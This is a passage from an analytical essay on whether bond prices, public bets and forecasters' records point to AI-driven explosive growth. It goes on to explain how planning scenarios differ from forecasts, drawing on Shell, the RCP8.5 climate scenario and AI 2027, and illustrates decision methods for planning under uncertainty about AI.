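| Chance of 10% growth | Rise in the ten-year real yield |
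|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 4.9 points |
| 100% | 15.1 points |

If investors were nearly certain of a boom, the effect on bond yields would be obvious. The effect of a one-in-five chance would be easy to miss, because ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can also move yields by a percentage point or more. The effect would be even smaller if investors expected the boom to start halfway through the decade.

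### Why yields have risen

Real yields are now fairly high. The ten-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the 30-year yield was around 3% in August, close to its highest in 18 years. Many estimates of the underlying real rate, with temporary influences removed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the equation above, a 12% chance of a boom would be enough to explain that rise.

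Other explanations fit just as well. Heavy borrowing raises interest rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth. Alphabet, Amazon and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025, and the US government expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion this year. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing is offsetting the effect for now. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields did not fall when investors sold AI shares in early November. However, that evidence covers only one week, which is too short to be a strong test.

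*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. The falls were largest around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

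Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in the underlying real rate over the three days around each AI release. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so these releases can't explain why it has risen since 2020. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise. Neither study rules out a gradual effect, since investors also learn about AI between releases, from company accounts or from using it at work.

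### If the gains go to a few

The fall in yields around good AI news could mean investors expect slower growth, or that they see less risk of an extreme outcome. It could also mean they expect fast growth but think few people will benefit. If AI mostly enriches shareholders in AI companies, everyone else may expect to be poorer and save more. The shareholders may also save much of their gains. The extra saving by both groups would lower the return on safe bonds even while the economy boomed.

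In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Blockworks points out that Maresca had predicted higher rates in an earlier paper, because people would rush to invest before AI replaced their wages. So whether rates rise or fall depends on who owns the AI and how others respond.

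The historical link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Chinn (2026), in *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?*, uses a chart from a 2016 study to question the claim that today's high real rates signal a coming boom. Chow and colleagues have since found that growth and interest rates rise together across countries when they use medium-term rates, which most earlier studies did not.

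Capital spending suggests higher expectations than bonds do. Research by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, discussed in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), suggests that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify technology companies' $1 trillion bet on AI. But companies can have other reasons to invest, such as fear of losing customers to a rival, and their expectations can be wrong.

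Judging by these prices, most investors probably don't think double-digit growth is likely in the next decade, unless they also expect the gains to go to very few people. The prices are compatible with investors seeing a 10% or even 20% chance of such growth.

### Bets on explosive growth

Moll's side of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* wins if US real GDP per person grows by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Moll has staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 on that side. On the other side, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 and MacAskill $10,000. The terms count only humans as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the bet a genuine disagreement and sided with Moll.

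At four-to-one odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of an explosion is 20%. If both sides care only about the expected payout, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's thinks it is lower. This assumes a dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. If an explosion made everyone so rich that money was worth half as much to them, the break-even chance would be 33%, and Moll could sensibly take the bet while believing the chance was 30%. For MacAskill, who would give any winnings to charity, the value of money in a boom depends on what the charity could do with it.

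The threshold is high enough that Moll would still win if GDP per person grew 10% a year from 2027 to 2033, nearly doubling. A win for Moll would therefore be evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, such as growth of 30% or 100% a year, but it wouldn't show that AI had failed to transform the economy. A loss would be much more informative, since a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

Other bets allow more time. Matthew Barnett has one with Ted Sanders, which he wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes this bet and proposes another on the same theme. The economist Bryan Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes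 dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. These terms suit someone confident that AI will matter but unsure whether it will help. Because a change for the worse also counts, a win for Karnofsky would not necessarily support forecasts of fast growth.

### Forecasters' records

Forecasts of AI capabilities have recently tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026).

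The new forecast may have been too high. In November METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's January range and well below 100. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to a more open-ended set of tasks by then, and the year isn't over. But Cotra, who follows AI professionally, was probably too low in January and too high a month later. In November the AI Futures Project also revised its dates, making them earlier.

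Predictions of economic booms, by contrast, have tended to be too high. In 2005 the economist Arnold Kling described a scenario in which American output per person would be more than five times as high by 2025, which requires growth of about 8.4% a year. Output per person rose from about $44,000 to $70,000, or to at most 1.6 times its 2005 level, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. Kling's scenario was one of four, so it is weaker evidence than a failed forecast would be. But computing power kept growing exponentially after 2005, so someone who predicted that correctly could still have been badly wrong about economic growth.

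Many economists are sceptical for this reason. When the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of European economists about AI and growth, Nicholas Bloom replied that GDP growth had been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing inventions. Charles Wyplosz asked what had happened to the growth effect of social media. These are fair points about past technology, but none of those inventions could do most of the work people do.

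### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to GDP?

There is little evidence that skill at other kinds of forecasting carries over to AI-driven explosive growth, because no forecast of such growth has yet proved correct. Forecasters can check their predictions of time horizons within months, but they have to wait years to check predictions of growth in the 2030s. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on geopolitical questions with a much shorter wait.

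People also combine forecasts of AI capabilities and economic growth in very different ways. Caplan admits he will probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI, but wants to bet against him again, this time on growth. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" on AI capabilities but expect single-digit growth. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts considered the survey's rapid scenario more likely than its respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

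A good record of predicting AI capabilities is a reason to trust someone's view of when AI will be able to do a task, but a much weaker reason to trust their view of how quickly hospitals will adopt it or what displaced workers will do next. Economists know more about adoption and labor markets, but their knowledge of earlier technologies may mislead them if they underestimate how soon AI will be able to do most work.

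Some of the survey's other questions will help test who understands the steps between AI progress and economic growth. Economists expect generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progress is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024. They expect AI to use 4% of the country's electricity, or 7% in the rapid case. Researchers can check both figures every year, long before they can measure growth in the 2040s.

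## How does a planning scenario differ from a forecast?

Someone who talks about AI doubling the economy by 2035 may be offering a forecast (it will probably happen), a conditional projection (it will happen if a trend continues) or a planning scenario (governments should have a plan in case it happens). Each needs different evidence.

| | What the author claims | How it can be wrong | How to judge it |
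|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An event will happen, or has a stated probability | The event doesn't happen, or events given a 20% chance happen far more or less often than that | Score it against outcomes |
| Conditional projection | If an assumption holds, a result follows | The assumption holds but the result doesn't follow | Check the reasoning, then ask how likely the assumption is |
| Planning scenario | A future is plausible enough to test plans against | It contradicts itself, or is too unlikely to matter | Ask whether it improved a decision |

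For example, "the largest training run of 2030 will use 625 times as much compute as that of 2026" is a forecast. Adding "if compute keeps growing fivefold a year" turns it into a projection that can hardly be wrong, because 5⁴ is 625. The remaining uncertainty is whether compute will keep growing that fast. The projection becomes a scenario when someone asks an energy ministry what it would do in such a world. If growth slows in 2028, the forecast will be wrong and the projection will still be true, but a ministry that built power stations because of the projection will have wasted money.

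### How Shell came to plan with scenarios

The American game theorist Herman Kahn often gets credit for inventing scenario planning, although Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the American approach came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French one focused on what should happen. Planners at the oil company Shell knew both approaches but instead required only that a scenario be plausible.

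In 1965, Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) argues that forecasts of this kind are dangerous because they are often right. They are built on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a major change makes a company's whole strategy obsolete. World oil demand in 1984, for example, was far outside the range that one large oil company had forecast in 1978.

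Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, found that the team's early scenarios were not much better than forecasts. They combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic growth, and put numbers on each combination, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with them. The team then began separating outcomes that were already determined from those that were still uncertain. For example, Wack explains that if heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will certainly see its effects within days, even though nobody there has noticed anything yet.

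Shell's planners expected Iran's oil reserves to start shrinking within about five years, which would give the country a reason to seek higher prices instead of producing more. Shell was therefore prepared for an oil crisis like the one in 1973, though it didn't know when one would come.

This history comes mostly from people who took part in it, so it is weak evidence that scenarios work better than forecasts. Wilkinson and Kupers also report that Shell's management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and nearly ended the practice at least three times. The most useful part of Wack's work was a forecast that oil producers would not keep raising output to meet demand, while the scenarios dealt with what remained uncertain.

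Much of the AI computing capacity due by the end of 2028 must already be under construction, so planners can treat it as nearly settled. Spending after 2028 and how quickly companies adopt AI are still open, so a useful set of scenarios would differ on those.

### When an unlikely future is worth preparing for

Suppose preparing for an event costs 1 and being unprepared when it happens costs 20. Without preparation, the expected loss is 20 times the probability of the event. Preparing is therefore worthwhile once the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A government can be right to prepare for an event it thinks is very unlikely.

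The 5% threshold applies only if preparation prevents the whole loss. The threshold rises to 10% if preparation prevents half the loss and to 20% if it prevents a quarter.

People who disagree about the future can therefore agree about what to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the middle half of economists gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 a chance of 7% to 20%. If being unprepared cost 20 times as much as preparing, preparing would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so all of them should support it. If being unprepared cost only seven times as much, the threshold would be about 14%, in the middle of their range, and they would have reason to disagree about whether to prepare.

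Without some judgement of probability, though, the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. Spending 1 to prevent an imagined disaster that would cost 20 million is worthwhile whenever its chance is above one in 20 million, and nobody can show that the chance is lower. People can imagine more such disasters than any budget could cover.

Some futures also call for opposite preparations. AI Frontiers points out that governments could face a debt crisis if they borrow against an AI boom that never comes. If they plan for modest growth and AI transforms the economy, they could face mass unemployment with outdated support for people who lose their jobs. A government can't fully prepare for both, so it has to judge which is more likely or look for steps that help in either case.

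### Choosing without probabilities

Two methods try to avoid relying on probabilities. In this invented example, a government chooses a retraining programme. The costs include the programme and any damage it fails to prevent.

| Programme | Cost if AI changes little | Cost if AI displaces many workers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| Small | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Large | 11 | 11 | 11 |

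Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the future that occurs. If AI displaces many workers, for example, a government with no programme pays 20 when it could have paid 11, so its regret is 9. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest worst regret, which here is the small programme. This limits how bad a mistake can be, which may appeal to officials who have to answer for their mistakes.

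The rule has serious weaknesses. It ignores probability, so it would give the same answer if mass displacement had a one-in-a-million chance. Its answer can also change when a rejected option is removed. Without the large programme in the table, the worst regret would be 6 for doing nothing and still 8 for the small programme, so the rule would select doing nothing. And the small programme, which the rule selects from the full table, is never the cheapest on average. Doing nothing costs least if the probability of mass displacement is below 55%, and the large programme costs least if it is above 55%.

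Analysts use robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, to look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They test each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to work under those conditions.

Whether a plan is robust depends on what counts as acceptable. If the government in the example can tolerate a cost of 12, only the large programme is robust, but if it can tolerate 15, the small one is too. Robustness also depends on which futures analysts choose to simulate. If they run 900 simulations with slow AI progress and 100 with fast progress, a plan that fails in every fast one still succeeds in 90% of runs. That share depends on the mix of simulations they chose, but readers could easily mistake it for a 90% chance of success.

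Robust decision making is still the better method for planning around AI, because it gives officials an easier question about probability to answer. They can ask whether the conditions that would make their plan fail are likely enough to justify guarding against them, rather than how fast AI will improve.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario from 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers chose it to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile, of futures without climate policy. But the energy modellers who built such scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated poorly with each other, and many people came to present RCP8.5 as "business as usual". In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop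 treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

Treating RCP8.5 as a forecast exaggerated first the danger and then the progress against it. In a new medium scenario, warming reaches 2.8°C by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5. But the older scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C, so Hausfather and colleagues credit policy and technology with reducing expected warming by about 0.7°C, less than half the difference from RCP8.5.

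In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues proposed seven new scenarios for climate research in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions at the RCP8.5 level had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that President Trump declared RCP8.5 "wrong, wrong, wrong". RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast, so it is not fair to call it wrong because those emissions are now implausible.

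RealClimate (2026) says that each round of climate modelling gets new scenarios and that researchers had planned this change for years. That explains why there are new scenarios, but not why the final version of the highest one has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5, a figure Pielke (2026) gives in *The Retreat Continues*. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made a more relevant criticism in 2017, when they questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. A scenario that requires more coal than people can mine is flawed, whether or not anybody believed it as a forecast.

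Dropping RCP8.5 doesn't rule out extreme warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. Even in the new medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues find about a 2% chance that warming reaches 4°C or more. If a sea wall's failure in a world that warm would cost 100 times as much as strengthening it, a 2% chance is enough to justify the work. In *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), PBL, the Dutch environmental planning agency, sees no reason to replace the national scenarios that Dutch planners use, since both ends of their range remain possible.

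### A story with a date in its title

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, which the group called its "best guess". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" in *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten. While the group was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI capabilities moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members had later medians. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying.

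The most likely year can come well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI that can do all research has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total probability first passes 50%.

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had delayed its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median-based date, which made the delay look longer than it was. The dates had still moved, with Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI going from 2028 to the end of 2030 and co-author Eli Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The authors share the blame for the confusion, since a "best guess" with a year in its title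 sounds like a forecast.

By November the group was forecasting automated AI researchers in 2027 after all. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up its own development about five months earlier than in the scenario. The scenario's timeline therefore seemed too fast in January and too slow in November. Someone using it only to plan for a very early arrival would not have needed to change the plan either time.

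Each event added to a story makes it less probable, just as each further condition lowers the odds of double-digit growth, but the added detail often makes the story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion provided a cause for the break, making it easier to imagine.

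Planners still need some detail. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. Writing out each step can reveal that two steps conflict, or that nobody has the authority to respond to one of them. The exact story will almost certainly not come true, but that matters little if the same preparations would help in many similar futures.

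### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Many institutions now publish AI scenarios without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Officials test a policy against each scenario, look for actions that help in several of them, and decide what to monitor.

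The health department adapted three of the five scenarios, all with advanced AI. It treated high capability, which is only one possible future, as a baseline assumption without any forecast to support it. This helps the department study the hardest cases, but it doesn't test what happens if, for example, hospitals reorganise around AI systems that never become reliable enough.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. Readers given three scenarios ordered from low to high are tempted to take the middle one as the best guess. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell had this problem in the 1970s and made two scenarios its norm from 1989.

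A survey could make readers more likely to treat the scenarios as forecasts. Anthropic reports that the typical American's expectations imply results close to the substantial scenario, and that around 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme one. That 10% is a share of respondents, not the probability of the extreme scenario. If everyone thought the extreme scenario had a 30% chance, it might still be nobody's central expectation, and the share could be zero.

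Van Vuuren and colleagues leave out probabilities because estimating them takes methods and personal judgements that many researchers don't share. Another objection to assigning probabilities is that the outcome depends on what people decide to do, as Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. The British scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government and can blend into one another, so the probability of a single scenario, such as Slow Burn, has no clear meaning. Managers may also ignore a scenario if they see that it has a low probability.

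One argument for giving probabilities is that readers who get none will supply their own, as they did with RCP8.5. Scenario authors have usually made a rough judgement of likelihood already. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than the rest. A planner who would act on a 5% chance needs to know whether the experts have 1% or 15% in mind.

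The best compromise is to leave scenarios without probabilities and publish probabilities for measurable outcomes. "A 10% chance that US growth exceeds 5% in 2030, if current policies continue" has a clear meaning, and people can score such estimates later. If experts disagree, they can publish the full range of their estimates, which may be all a planner needs.

### Using an exponential projection in a plan

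A planner who uses an exponential trend should write down what keeps it going and work out what happens if that changes. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, and the record for a single site has been growing 2.3-fold a year. Suppose a grid company hopes to host the largest site in three years:

| Assumption | Largest site in three years |
|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.3-fold a year | 12 gigawatts |
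| The doubling time lengthens to 18 months | 4 gigawatts |
| Growth stops after one more doubling | 2 gigawatts |

The company could look for land and start seeking permits for 12 gigawatts, reserve equipment for four and order equipment for two. It would then spend heavily only on capacity it needs in all three cases. Wack advises including a case without surprises, because managers tend to reject the whole set if none of the cases matches their own expectations.

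Planners also need to choose in advance what evidence would change their minds. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, lists early symptoms of an AI take-off, such as rapid advances in capability and flows of money, chips and talent into AI. Later symptoms include rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the relative value of cognitive work and, finally, rapid economic growth. The early symptoms have already appeared, but a bubble would also bring large investment. Growth comes so late that a government that waited for it before acting could lose years. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, almost all the differences in jobs and wages appear after 2027.

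Better indicators lie in between. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI use speeds up in regulated fields such as health care, and whether pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain. Each indicator should have a threshold and an action set in advance, which makes unwelcome evidence harder to explain away. For example, a government could decide now to expand retraining if unemployment among office workers stays two percentage points above its usual level for six months.

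Scenarios need revision dates too, since AI can change faster than institutions publish. The British government developed its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. By then, AI could complete software tasks at least ten times as long as in 2023. Shell now updates its scenarios when it sees a need, but it could miss one. For AI, it seems safer to schedule a review about every six months, and to hold one earlier if an indicator crosses its threshold. Scheduled reviews also let people change a scenario without appearing to admit a mistake.

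The strongest general rule is to prefer steps that keep options open. In the retraining example, suppose the government can spend 1 now on designing the large programme and passing the necessary law. A year later it will know whether AI is about to displace many workers, and it can launch the programme, at a cost of 11, only if it needs to. If the chance of mass displacement is 30%, the average costs are:

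| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 |
| Launch the large programme now | 11 |
| Spend 1 now and decide in a year | 4.3 |

Spending 1 and waiting is the cheapest choice for any probability between about 11% and 91%. People who disagree widely about AI could therefore support the same first step.

This works only if the warning comes early enough. If the government learned of the displacement so late that the programme could prevent only half the damage, it would pay 11 for the programme and still lose 10. The total of 21 is worse than the 20 it would lose by doing nothing, so the preparation would have been wasted. If the government expected the warning to come that late, it would have to choose today between the large programme and none, and the choice would depend heavily on how likely the displacement was. When AI might improve quickly, fewer decisions can safely wait for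 better evidence.
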